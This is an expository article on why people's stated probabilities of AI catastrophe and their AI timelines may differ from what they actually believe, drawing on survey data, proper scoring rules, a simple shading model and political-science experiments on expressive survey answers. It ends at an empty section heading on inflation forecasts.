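# Expressive and advocacy-driven forecasts on AI risk and AI timelines

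## Stated probabilities, beliefs and the reasons the two can differ

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on the world usually give a probability or a date. The probability, informally called p(doom), is one person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The date, called a timeline, is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a timeline when he wrote that AI was only "a few years" from being better than humans at essentially everything. Senator Bernie Sanders read that line to the US Senate, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

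Estimates of p(doom) span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an academic review, lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and the computer scientist Yann LeCun below 0.01%. Much of that spread may be honest disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so two researchers can differ because they have read different things.

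The probability or date a forecaster states can differ from the one they believe. An expressive forecast is one that someone chooses partly for the satisfaction of taking a side or to signal that they have taken it. An advocacy-driven forecast is one that someone chooses partly to influence a published figure, a policy or an audience. If either motive leads someone to knowingly give an answer they don't believe, they are misreporting. This can happen in forecasts that warn and in forecasts that reassure.

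### What a 5% chance by 2100 means

Someone who gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is stating how confident they are, since there is no record of earlier cases to count. They think extinction by then is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty. Because this forecast concerns a single event, it can't be checked the way everyday forecasts can. If someone gives a 5% chance to hundreds of different everyday events, about one in twenty of them should happen.

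Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20%, yet told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have no past events similar enough to count from and no theory good enough to calculate from. That is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 5% as a finding, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster is sincere, since a person can report a hunch faithfully or overstate or understate it.

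A forecast also needs a clear event, a deadline and any conditions. "Doom" means extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control to others, as Scribner notes. Deadlines vary too. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction, provided she thought regulation or a slowdown was likely.

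Small probabilities are also easy to misread. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', although the two differ by less than three percentage points. To show such differences more clearly, statisticians often convert a probability p to log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which spreads out very small and very large probabilities. On this scale, 50% is 0, 3% is −3.5 and 0.38% is −5.6. Going from 0.38% to 3% is a change of 2.1 units, compared with 0.1 for an increase of the same number of percentage points from 50%.

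### From a hunch to a headline

The most familiar 5% estimate of AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted, and the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the version that asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

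Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out much of this detail. The headline omitted disempowerment and presented the median of a very wide spread of answers as the researchers' shared view. Using the mean would have given 16%. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was more accurate, since a median of 5% means that at least half the answers were 5% or higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build AI that far exceeds human ability, instead cited the 2023 survey's finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's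 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

Individuals' figures are quoted with even less context. In March 2026 Sanders put Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" into the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the building of AI data centers until Congress passes certain safeguards. The quotation has no time frame. The same findings also include a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A month earlier, Sanders had told the Senate that the company leaders were "perhaps" exaggerating or wrong about some detail, but he urged his colleagues to listen carefully anyway.

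Scholars also reuse these numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits its list of personal estimates partly to Wikipedia and to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses publicly stated figures in a model that weighs growth against extinction. Both works include LeCun's "below 0.01%", so dismissive estimates get repeated as well as alarming ones, although LeCun too, according to Scribner, considers any guess on the subject a wild one. People can also change a forecast when they repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, which means by 2036, but Shendruk, while attacking his number, restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

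### Why AI questions invite shading

Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for regulation after Hubinger and a departing colleague spoke out. Forecasters who see that a stated probability can have this effect may have a reason to give a high one if they want regulation, or a low one if they fear it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people interpreted Hubinger's post as a public-relations blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and noted that leading figures in AI had said much the same for years. The post alone cannot settle which reading is right, because Hubinger could have written ">10%" whether he believed it, wanted to signal his allegiance or was selling something.

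A stated probability can also signal which camp a person belongs to. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment within the AI safety community, though they offer no measurement of this. A low number can likewise signal membership in the opposing camp. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times what they would accept from a techno-optimist. That implies a limit of around 0.015%, which makes the number a condition of belonging to the group as well as a forecast.

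Little stops forecasters from giving in to these temptations. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the remedy proposed by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of modern forecasting research, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This works poorly for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check one that came true. Harford adds that people also use forecasts to make small talk, get attention and build a reputation, which they can do without being accurate. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, made his name by heavily advertising the predictions that had come true.

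### Four sources of a biased figure

In a hypothetical survey, an institute asks ten researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and publishes the mean of their answers, 15%. If the mean belief in the profession is actually 5%, what could explain the ten-point difference?

Stated probabilities might be a form of expression. A respondent who believes the probability is 5% might write 15% because her colleagues treat low numbers as complacent, or because it feels good to stand with the people who take the danger seriously. She doesn't care what the institute running the survey does with the mean.

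A stated probability might differ from the respondent's belief because it is advocacy. For example, a respondent believes 5% but writes 15% because a minister will read the published mean. If the institute cancelled publication, she would write 5%. Someone who believes 15% and announces it loudly to change policy is campaigning, but the forecast is honest because it matches the belief.

The respondent would also arrive at 15% through congenial inference, which means reaching an answer that suits one's side through biased recall or reasoning on the spot, without intending to mislead. In this case, she had no settled number when the form arrived. She thinks of the most alarming incidents, follows the arguments she already likes, stops at 15% and believes it. The same process can protect a low estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk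 from AI?* (2026) that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities he might find there. Someone in that state who answers "1%" is sincerely reporting a belief he has avoided examining.

Selection can skew a survey even if every respondent reports exactly what they believe, because people who would have said 1% may have deleted the invitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how large the effect can be. It put a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey to a self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Some of that gap comes from changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress, so it does not measure selection alone. AI Impacts has a good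 reply to the charge that worried people inflated its own result, which is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

Only expression and advocacy involve insincere answers, which affects which remedies might work. Paying for accuracy can get a respondent who believes 5% but reports 15% to report 5% instead. A respondent who reasoned her way to 15% has no hidden 5% to reveal, although payment might make her think harder. Paying the people who answered also can't recover the views of those who never replied. Anonymity addresses even less of the problem, because it removes the audience for a signal but still lets a respondent bent on advocacy skew the aggregate. In a 2025 expert study of AI risks that MIT Sloan described, the researchers collected answers anonymously and reported only aggregates, which limits the influence of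 individual interests.

Every step of the example also applies to a panel that publishes 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimation because, they argue, advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and so carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can limit people's freedom, but it is a poor way to detect insincerity. Leaving AI unregulated is also a policy, and low estimates help its supporters argue for it.

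### Proper scoring and the Brier score

When a question resolves, forecasters can be scored with a proper scoring rule, under which they expect the best score if they report the probability they actually believe. The standard example is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

To see why it is proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability is p. She expects to score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is

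p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting her belief. If she believes 5%, reporting 5% gives an expected score of 0.0475, and reporting 15% gives 0.0575. Exaggerating by ten percentage points therefore worsens her expected score by 0.01, but exaggerating by one point worsens it by only 0.0001, so the rule does little to discourage small exaggerations.

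A proper scoring rule also assumes that the forecaster has a single probability in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people usually have a wide range for AI risk, and that the rule then rewards reporting the mean of that range. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that the right figure is 0.5% and 10% likely that it is 45.5%. Her honest answer is the mean, 5%, even though she thinks the risk is probably tiny. Someone who forecasts 5% but seems relaxed about the risk is therefore not necessarily misreporting her belief.

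### A simple model of shading

The motives and the penalty fit into one formula. It is an illustration with invented values, and nothing in it comes from data on AI forecasters. A forecaster believes p and will be one of n people whose mean the organizer publishes. She chooses her report q to maximize

e·q + a·q/n − k(q − p)².

Here e is the expressive reward for a higher number, and a is the advocacy reward the forecaster gets from moving the published mean. We divide a by n because she controls only one nth of that mean. The last term is the Brier penalty without the part she cannot affect, and k is the weight she puts on accuracy, whether because she is paid for it, cares about her reputation or dislikes lying.

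Raising q a little gains her e + a/n and costs her 2k(q − p). She stops where the two are equal, which gives

q* = p + (e + a/n)/(2k).

Let p = 0.05, k = 1, e = 0.1 and a = 1. With ten forecasters, she reports 0.05 + (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and each motive adds five percentage points. With a hundred, she reports 0.05 + (0.1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.105, because advocacy now adds only half a point while expression still adds five. A larger pool weakens the advocacy motive because each answer has less effect on the mean, but the pleasure of taking a side doesn't depend on how many others answer. If everyone in the pool resembles her, the mean will stay above 10% at any sample size, so a bigger survey will estimate it more precisely without bringing it down to the 5% they believe.

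The advocacy half of that result assumes that a stays fixed as the pool grows, but a may grow too, because a survey of thousands attracts headlines that a panel of ten would not. If the hundred-person version is ten times as influential as the ten-person one, then a = 10, a/n is again 0.1, and she reports 15% as before.

The accuracy penalty restrains both motives. If k rises to 5 in the ten-person panel, the report falls to 7%. If k is zero, the formula no longer applies, because the forecaster gains from every extra point and reports 100%. Few real respondents do that, which suggests that conscience or fear of ridicule provides some restraint even when nobody scores their forecasts. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) contains the most similar published model, which also allows for such restraint. It gives each respondent a value for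 honesty, a value for "cheerleading" and, in some conditions, a payment for the correct answer. The paper's experiments concern American party supporters, not AI. A forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 has little besides the value for honesty to keep her report near her belief.

Reversing the signs of e and a describes a person who wants the risk to look small. With the original values and ten forecasters, the formula puts her report at −5%, but probabilities can't be negative, so she writes 0%. She can go only five points below her belief, while someone who wants the risk to look large has ninety-five points above it. If the panel has five of each, all privately believing 5%, the mean is 7.5%, even though the two camps have equally strong motives to misreport. This upward tilt comes from averaging percentages. If the panel averaged log odds instead, the five reports of 0% would swamp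 the others, because 0% is infinitely far from 5% on that scale.

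## Estimating how much of a partisan gap in survey answers is insincere

Since 2004, political scientists have tried to measure how strong the urge to take a side is by studying what American Democrats and Republicans say about matters of fact. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) recounts that in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats said unemployment had improved since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. Some of the Democrats who didn't say it had improved may have known this but preferred not to give him the credit.

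The partisan gap is the difference between the two parties' average answers. To estimate how much of it is insincere, researchers usually give a random group of respondents a reason or an opportunity to answer honestly, then see whether the gap shrinks. None of these experiments concerned AI.

### Payment for correct answers

In 2008 Bullock and colleagues offered some respondents an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for every correct answer, making each one worth about 17 cents. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11.8% of the response scale without the offer and 5.3% with it. People who give up a partisan answer for 17 cents probably didn't hold it very firmly.

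Payment can only work on people who think another answer is more likely to be right. In the researchers' model, a Democrat gives probability p to the answer that flatters her party and gets satisfaction c from choosing it. Being right is worth 1 to her in itself, plus any payment I. With two possible answers, she chooses the flattering one whenever

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

If she thinks the flattering answer has a 20% chance of being right, she chooses it only if c is at least 0.6 when nobody pays her, or at least 1.2 when the payment I is 1. If she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the threshold is zero at any payment, so even a slight preference for cheering for her party is enough for her to choose the flattering answer.

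In a second experiment in 2012, Bullock and colleagues paid some respondents for correct answers and others for either a correct answer or "don't know". The partisan gap was 14.5% of the scale with no payment, 5.8% with payment for correct answers only, and 2.8% with payment for both. Respondents who could earn money for "don't know" chose it 48% of the time, although it paid only a fifth to a third as much as a correct answer.

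The drop from 5.8% to 2.8% is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the experimenters placed every "don't know" at the same neutral point for both parties, while the comparison group had no such option. If 48% of answers move to a shared point and the rest stay as far apart as before, a 5.8% gap shrinks to about 3%, very close to the observed 2.8%. The experiment shows that many respondents knew they were guessing, but not whether their guesses were cheerleading or honest attempts that relied on trust in their party.

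Payment also had less effect on more political questions. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of errors that flattered the respondent's party minus the percentage that embarrassed it. Across their two studies, paying $1 or $2 per correct answer cut this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the questions mentioned President Bush, the effect of payment was about half as large and no longer distinguishable from chance, although the sample was too small to establish that the mention caused the difference.

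In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) asked about facts that the parties dispute, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Malka and Adelman report that most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and that paying respondents for correct answers removed about a third of the total. In a follow-up on COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, the gaps persisted when wrong answers cost respondents money. So most of the disagreement remains under payment on the questions where insincerity would matter most.

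If the gap shrinks when respondents are paid for correct answers, that doesn't prove anyone had been lying. Paid respondents may look up the answer, which is why researchers set time limits and include questions that are very hard to answer without cheating. Respondents may also give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, especially when the two parties trust different authorities on the question.

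### Honesty requests and unasked questions

Researchers can ask people to be accurate. Prior and colleagues told one group that accurate answers were really important to the research, and that group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 9.9 in the control group and 3.8 in the group they paid. A request costs nothing, needs no answer key, and gives respondents little reason to cheat or to guess what the researcher thinks. But it is a weak treatment, so if the gap doesn't change, the answers may have been sincere or the respondents may have ignored the request. A similar appeal had no significant effect in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

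Other researchers try to work out what question respondents would rather have been asked. A diner who had terrible food but excellent service may call the service terrible if that is the only question on the card. If she can also rate the food, she may rate the service more fairly. Similarly, partisans often label an opinion they share as a fact, but they do so less if they can first say they agree with it.

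Giving people a separate question where they can express their feelings targets misreporting better than payment does, because it doesn't also reward them for thinking harder. The result can still mislead, because the extra question may bring new considerations to mind or clarify what the original question meant. The extra question also has to match the feeling that people want to express. In one experiment in *The Big Lie* (Fahey, 2022), adding such a question made answers more partisan instead of less.

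### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. People in one random group see, say, four statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group sees the same four plus the statement of interest. If the groups agree with 2.0 and 2.3 statements on average, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement. If 40% agree when asked directly, the ten-point difference may come from insincere answers.

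The secrecy of a list experiment protects people who fear what others will think, but it does much less to stop people who enjoy cheering for their side, since they can still include the partisan statement when they count the items they agree with. A list experiment that finds no insincerity is therefore poor evidence that people meant what they said. Bullock and colleagues raised this doubt before most of the list experiments on partisan answers had appeared.

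Evidence that survey answers are sincere is more persuasive when it comes from several methods. Graham and Yair (2023) used honesty requests, a list experiment and unasked questions to test whether people who say that Donald Trump really won the 2020 election believe it. They found very little insincerity. Confident believers also gave stable answers over time, which is unusual for political misperceptions.

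### The inauguration photographs

If a question is easy enough, researchers can estimate insincerity without changing anyone's incentives. In January 2017 the White House claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed people photographs of his crowd and of Barack Obama's in 2009, labelled only A and B, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, compared with 4% of Democrats. By vote, the figures were 15% of Trump voters, 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters.

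A few people in any group will misread a question or click carelessly, so the 4% of Democrats who chose the wrong picture is a rough measure of ordinary error. That leaves around 11% of Republicans who probably gave an answer they could see was false. Biased recall can't explain their answers, because they had nothing to recall. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) describes a replication in which more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong picture.

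This is some of the best evidence that people misreport in surveys, but it gives little indication of how often they do. The method requires a claim that nobody could sincerely believe but some people would still want to assert, and the two studies that have used it both asked about the same pair of crowds. The result is also evidence against widespread misreporting, since about 85% of Republicans looked at the photographs and gave the answer that embarrassed their president.

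### Florida's mail voters

Researchers can also check survey answers against official records. In July 2020, while Trump was attacking mail-in voting, a team in Florida asked registered voters how they usually voted and compared their answers with the state's files. About 4,000 of the 11,000 respondents had voted by mail in both 2016 and 2018. According to Good Authority's *Do you usually vote by mail?* (2020), roughly one in four Republicans in this group said they didn't usually vote by mail, compared with 10% of Democrats and 15% of independents. Among Republicans who supported Trump, the share was nearly one in three.

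Republicans who usually voted in person were no more likely than Democrats to get their own habits wrong. The difference appeared only where the true answer had become awkward, so it isn't simply that Republicans had worse memories.

The researchers interpreted this in two ways. In a 2021 draft, *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking*, Smith, Shino and colleagues deliberately wrote "misremember" and "misrecall" rather than "misreport". Shino, Smith and Uribe published the study a year later under the title *Lying for Trump?* The state's files show that the answers were wrong, but not whether the voters knew it. Some voters might also have taken "usually" to cover their whole lives rather than just two recent elections.

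### How much of the gap disappears

In 2026 the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalyzed the original data from 44 American studies, which came from 25 articles and preprints. They covered 52 treatments and about 71,000 respondents. He put every answer on a scale from 0, the most Democratic response, to 1, the most Republican, and estimated

answer = b₀ + b₁·Republican + b₂·Treatment + b₃·(Republican × Treatment) + error.

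Here b₁ is the partisan gap in the control group and b₃ is the change in that gap when people receive the treatment. Graham estimated both for each study and then averaged across studies. The control gap was about 0.19, or 19% of the scale, and the change was −0.047. This left a gap of about 14%. The share that disappeared was

0.047 / 0.19 ≈ 0.25,

or a quarter.

Suppose that Republicans average 0.60 and Democrats 0.41 in a control group. Treated Republicans might average 0.577 and treated Democrats 0.434, which would shrink the gap by about a quarter, from 0.19 to 0.143. Both parties move by about the same amount here, but the gap would shrink just as much if only one party moved, by the full 0.047. The treatment could produce this drop by changing a few people's answers a lot or many people's answers slightly, so the drop doesn't mean that a quarter of respondents were insincere.

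The estimate of 0.047 has a standard error of 0.007, so the average reduction is probably between about 17% and 32% of the gap. Individual studies vary far more. Graham estimated that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.03 across studies, so a new study of the same kind could plausibly find no reduction at all, or one of more than half the average gap. The average reduction of about a quarter describes past experiments well, but using it to correct a new survey could make the result badly wrong.

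The reduction also depended on the method. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about 0.06, roughly a third, across 23 treatments. Requests and unasked questions each reduced it by about 0.02, and only one of the five articles on unasked questions gave consistent evidence of any effect. The evidence from the photographs and the Florida records was strong but came from very few studies. List experiments showed no effect, on average or in any single study.

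Payment gives the highest estimate of insincerity, a third of the gap. Some of that third may be something else, because payment is also the treatment most likely to make people look up answers or guess what the researcher wants. A quarter may be too low, because other treatments may be too weak to remove all the insincerity. Stronger treatments don't reliably work better, though. Neither of the two experiments that varied the size of the payment showed convincingly that more money had more effect. Three experiments compared payment with a request, and payment clearly had more effect in only one.

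Whichever estimate is right, most of the partisan gap remains, and partisan differences account for a modest part of people's answers. Across 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81 without the treatment and 0.86 with it.

Graham found no reliable evidence that strong partisans or educated people are more prone to expressive answers, though strong partisans might have more reason to cheer for their side and educated people might know better which answer helps it. On a measure of party-friendly answers that runs from −1 to 1, the treatments reduced bias by 0.038 among people who only leaned toward a party and by 0.042 among strong partisans. The reduction was 0.058 among people with no more than a high school diploma and 0.043 among those with graduate degrees. Single studies had suggested that such groups do differ. In the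 photograph experiment, according to Malka and Adelman, the difference between Trump and Clinton voters was 9 points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one.

### Misreporting or congenial inference

If the partisan gap shrinks when people are paid for correct answers, that is consistent with two explanations. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate, remembers that the president is a Republican and infers that the rate must be high. If she is offered $2 for a correct answer, she may think for longer, distrust that shortcut and give a lower figure. Another Democrat might already know the lower figure but give it only when paid. Both would give the high figure without payment and the lower one with it, but only the second was misreporting her belief, because the first had inferred the high figure from a shortcut that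 suited her party.

One way to separate misreporting from biased reasoning is to announce the payment only after respondents have read the question and had a chance to reason their way to the answer they like. This works for the first question at most, because respondents then expect to be paid for the next one. Peterson and Iyengar let respondents search for information before answering. Payment narrowed the partisan gaps in their answers but didn't change which sources they chose. This suggests misreporting, since fairer reasoning might have led them to sources less friendly to their party. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because people can read the same article and weigh it differently.

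Graham's comparisons by partisanship and education don't separate misreporting from congenial inference. Both accounts predict larger effects among strong partisans and the well educated, and he found neither. The photographs show that some people misreport, but on most topics nobody knows how much of the quarter is misreporting and how much is congenial inference.

A forecaster who has made a congenial inference is not hiding a different number, so an accuracy incentive can only prompt her to make a new judgment, with more care than she usually takes. The new forecast may well be better, but it is a worse guide than her original one to what she will tell a minister next week, when nobody is paying her and she reasons in her usual way.

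The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know what evidence forecasters have seen, because both processes make two camps look further apart than their information justifies. But a probability of AI catastrophe summarizes many uncertain considerations, and Graham thinks the distinction matters most for judgments of that kind.

### Whether expressive answers predict behavior

Malka and Adelman doubt that researchers should remove the insincere part of an answer. They accept that some people misreport, but argue that the partisan loyalty behind a false answer also affects how people act. A voter who says the economy is terrible because he dislikes the president will probably vote against the president even if he privately knows the economy is fine. If he is made to admit this, he can still decide the president doesn't deserve the credit.

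The first experiment by Bullock and colleagues provides some evidence that less honest survey answers can predict vote intention better than more honest ones. Among people who received no payment, a one-standard-deviation shift toward Democratic-friendly answers was associated with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama. Among those who could earn a prize, the difference was 13 points.

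Malka and Adelman also cite an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, who paid everyone for correct answers but varied whether the payment depended on each person's own answer or on the majority answer of a group. The partisan gap was about 5 points in the first case and about 13 in the second. A person in a group can express her loyalties with little risk to her payment, because her answer will rarely change the majority's. A single vote rarely changes an election either, so Malka and Adelman conclude that an ordinary survey with no payment is closer to real political life.

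Graham replies that a measure of belief should be judged on whether it captures belief, not on how well it correlates with behavior. Someone who doesn't think an election was stolen isn't a believer, even if he marches with people who are. That seems right for published probabilities, since readers take a 15% chance of catastrophe as a statement about catastrophe, not about the forecaster's politics. Malka and Adelman's point is still useful to a reader who wants to know which bill a forecaster will support, since the expressive number may predict that better than the honest one.

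Their evidence also comes mostly from expressive behavior, such as voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters can choose whatever feels good to them. The head of an AI company deciding whether to release a model is more like the person in Robbett and Matthews' experiment whose answer determined the payment. Private beliefs may matter more in that position, although nobody has tested this on AI executives.

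### What carries over to AI

The safest conclusion is that some people knowingly give false survey answers just for the satisfaction of supporting a side. Some AI forecasters probably do the same, and the research gives no reason to suspect people who warn of catastrophe more than people who dismiss it. It also gives no reason to assume that experts are more sincere because they are educated or less sincere because they care about the subject. However, Graham's highest education category was a graduate degree, and most of his respondents had no professional reputation at stake.

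The figure of a quarter doesn't apply directly to AI forecasts. It comes from members of two established parties answering questions that mostly had known answers. The camps in AI are looser, and many forecasters belong to neither. The effects also differ by topic, for reasons nobody can yet explain. Graham found the strongest evidence of expressive answers on subjects such as the economy, guns and immigration, and some of the weakest on COVID-19. AI risk might resemble either group. People also usually state AI risk as a number of their own choosing. For open-ended questions and sliders, Graham's estimates were similar in size to those for other formats but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

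Removing a given share of a gap between two probabilities also gives different results depending on the scale used. The AI experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by 2100. They aren't rival parties, and nothing shows that any of their disagreement was insincere, but their figures can illustrate the problem. Lowering the experts' figure to remove a quarter of the gap would bring it to about 2.3% if the gap is measured in percentage points, or 1.8% if it is measured in log odds. Raising the superforecasters' figure instead would be just as consistent with the research, since a smaller gap doesn't show which group was exaggerating.

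Only some of these methods work well for forecasts about AI risk. The photograph test needs an answer that no sincere person could give, and AI risk hardly has one, since apparently serious estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. The Florida check has no equivalent here, because no official file records what a forecaster believes. Paying for correct answers requires knowing which answers are correct, so researchers who pay for predictions have to wait to see what happens. Honesty requests, list experiments and unasked questions don't require a known answer. For instance, an organizer could let half of a panel say how strongly they favor regulating AI before asking for a probability, then compare the two halves. If the answers differed, the extra question might have relieved an urge to take a side, or it might have changed what people were thinking about. Similar answers could mean that the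 panel was sincere or that the organizer chose the wrong extra question.

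## Paying for accuracy on questions about the future

When researchers pay for correct predictions, respondents can't look up the answer, because it doesn't exist yet, and they have no reason to guess which authority the researcher trusts, because payment depends on what happens. The drawback is that researchers have to wait for the results. Graham and Yair, whose other tests of the stolen-election claim found little insincerity, call this design "betting on the future". The main experiments are about American politics and the US economy, not AI, but their questions are closer to AI forecasting than a quiz about past unemployment is.

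The researcher asks everyone the same question about a coming event and randomly chooses who will earn money for being right. Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two groups' answers then comes from the payment. If the question has two possible answers, the estimate of how many of a camp's predictions are sincere is

share predicting the event when paid / share predicting it when unpaid.

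For numerical forecasts, the same ratio divides the gap between the camps with payment by the gap without it. A gap of 8 points with payment and 10 without suggests that 80% of the disagreement is sincere. Both versions assume that the payment is large enough to make every cheerleader give up the flattering answer, and that it has no other effect. If the payment is too small, the estimate of sincerity is too high. If it also makes people think harder, the estimate is too low, because some careless but sincere answers change too.

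### Bets on Trump's return to office

In late November 2020, Trump was claiming that evidence of fraud would overturn his defeat. Graham and Yair asked 932 Republicans who would be president on January 21, then let them choose a Trump or Biden ticket for a $100 draw. A ticket could win only if the man it named was president that day. With no money at stake, 26.6% predicted Trump, but only 20.9% chose his ticket. The second figure is 79% of the first, so about four in five of the Republicans who predicted Trump seem to have meant it.

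Everyone in that study answered both questions, so it had no control group. Some people may have stuck to their first answer to look consistent, and others may have changed it only because they were asked again. In July 2021 the researchers addressed this by randomly splitting a sample in two and asking about a rumor that Trump would return to office by the end of August. One half chose tickets for a $500 draw straight away, while the other half first answered without a stake and then chose tickets. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted his return without a stake, compared with 14.5% of those who chose tickets straight away. When the group that had answered without a stake chose tickets, its figure fell to 13.8%. The sincere share is therefore 97% based on the two groups' first answers, or 93% based on the same people's two answers.

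These percentages are uncertain because the 0.4-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.6, so insincere answers could plausibly make up almost a quarter of the 14.9%. Some people probably also answered carelessly, since 7.6% of Democrats without a stake predicted that Trump would return. If the same share of Republicans answered carelessly, about half of the apparent believers were neither sincere nor cheerleading, and money didn't change their answers. Subtracting the Democrats' share from the Republicans' corrects for this and leaves a party gap of 7.3 points without a stake and 6.2 with one. That gives a sincere share of 85%, with a much wider margin of error.

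A ticket also shows only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. A Republican who gave Trump a 40% chance and one who gave him no chance should both have taken the Biden ticket. The choice of ticket would be useless for most AI risks, because a forecaster who says 15% but believes 5% would bet against the event at either probability.

### A $2 bonus for economic forecasts

Graham used the design again in spring 2025, this time with economic figures the government hadn't released yet. Democrats and Republicans had swapped views of the economy within months of Trump's return to office, which looked a lot like cheerleading. Graham asked over 2,800 Americans to predict unemployment, inflation and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output. He offered a randomly chosen group $2 for the correct number.

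*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without a bonus for accuracy and 0.38 with it. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican was more optimistic than a randomly chosen Democrat about 62% of the time without the bonus and 61% with it. The estimated sincere share of the gap is the 86% that remained with the bonus, and the 14% reduction could easily be due to chance. When Graham sorted the answers only by whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, the bonus didn't shrink the gap at all.

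The respondents did notice the money, since those who could earn the bonus took longer and were more likely to look up information. Their extra effort didn't clearly change the gap between the parties, which also counts against congenial inference, because more careful thought should have narrowed the gap. Graham checked this by asking people to write down their thoughts before they answered, and the bonus made little difference to the tone or content of what they wrote. He doesn't rule out a small amount of cheerleading, and he warns against extending the result to other topics. Graham and Yair mention a similar experiment from March 2020, which also found no effect when researchers paid Democrats and Republicans to forecast COVID-19 cases for April.

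### Inflation forecasts before and after the 2024 election

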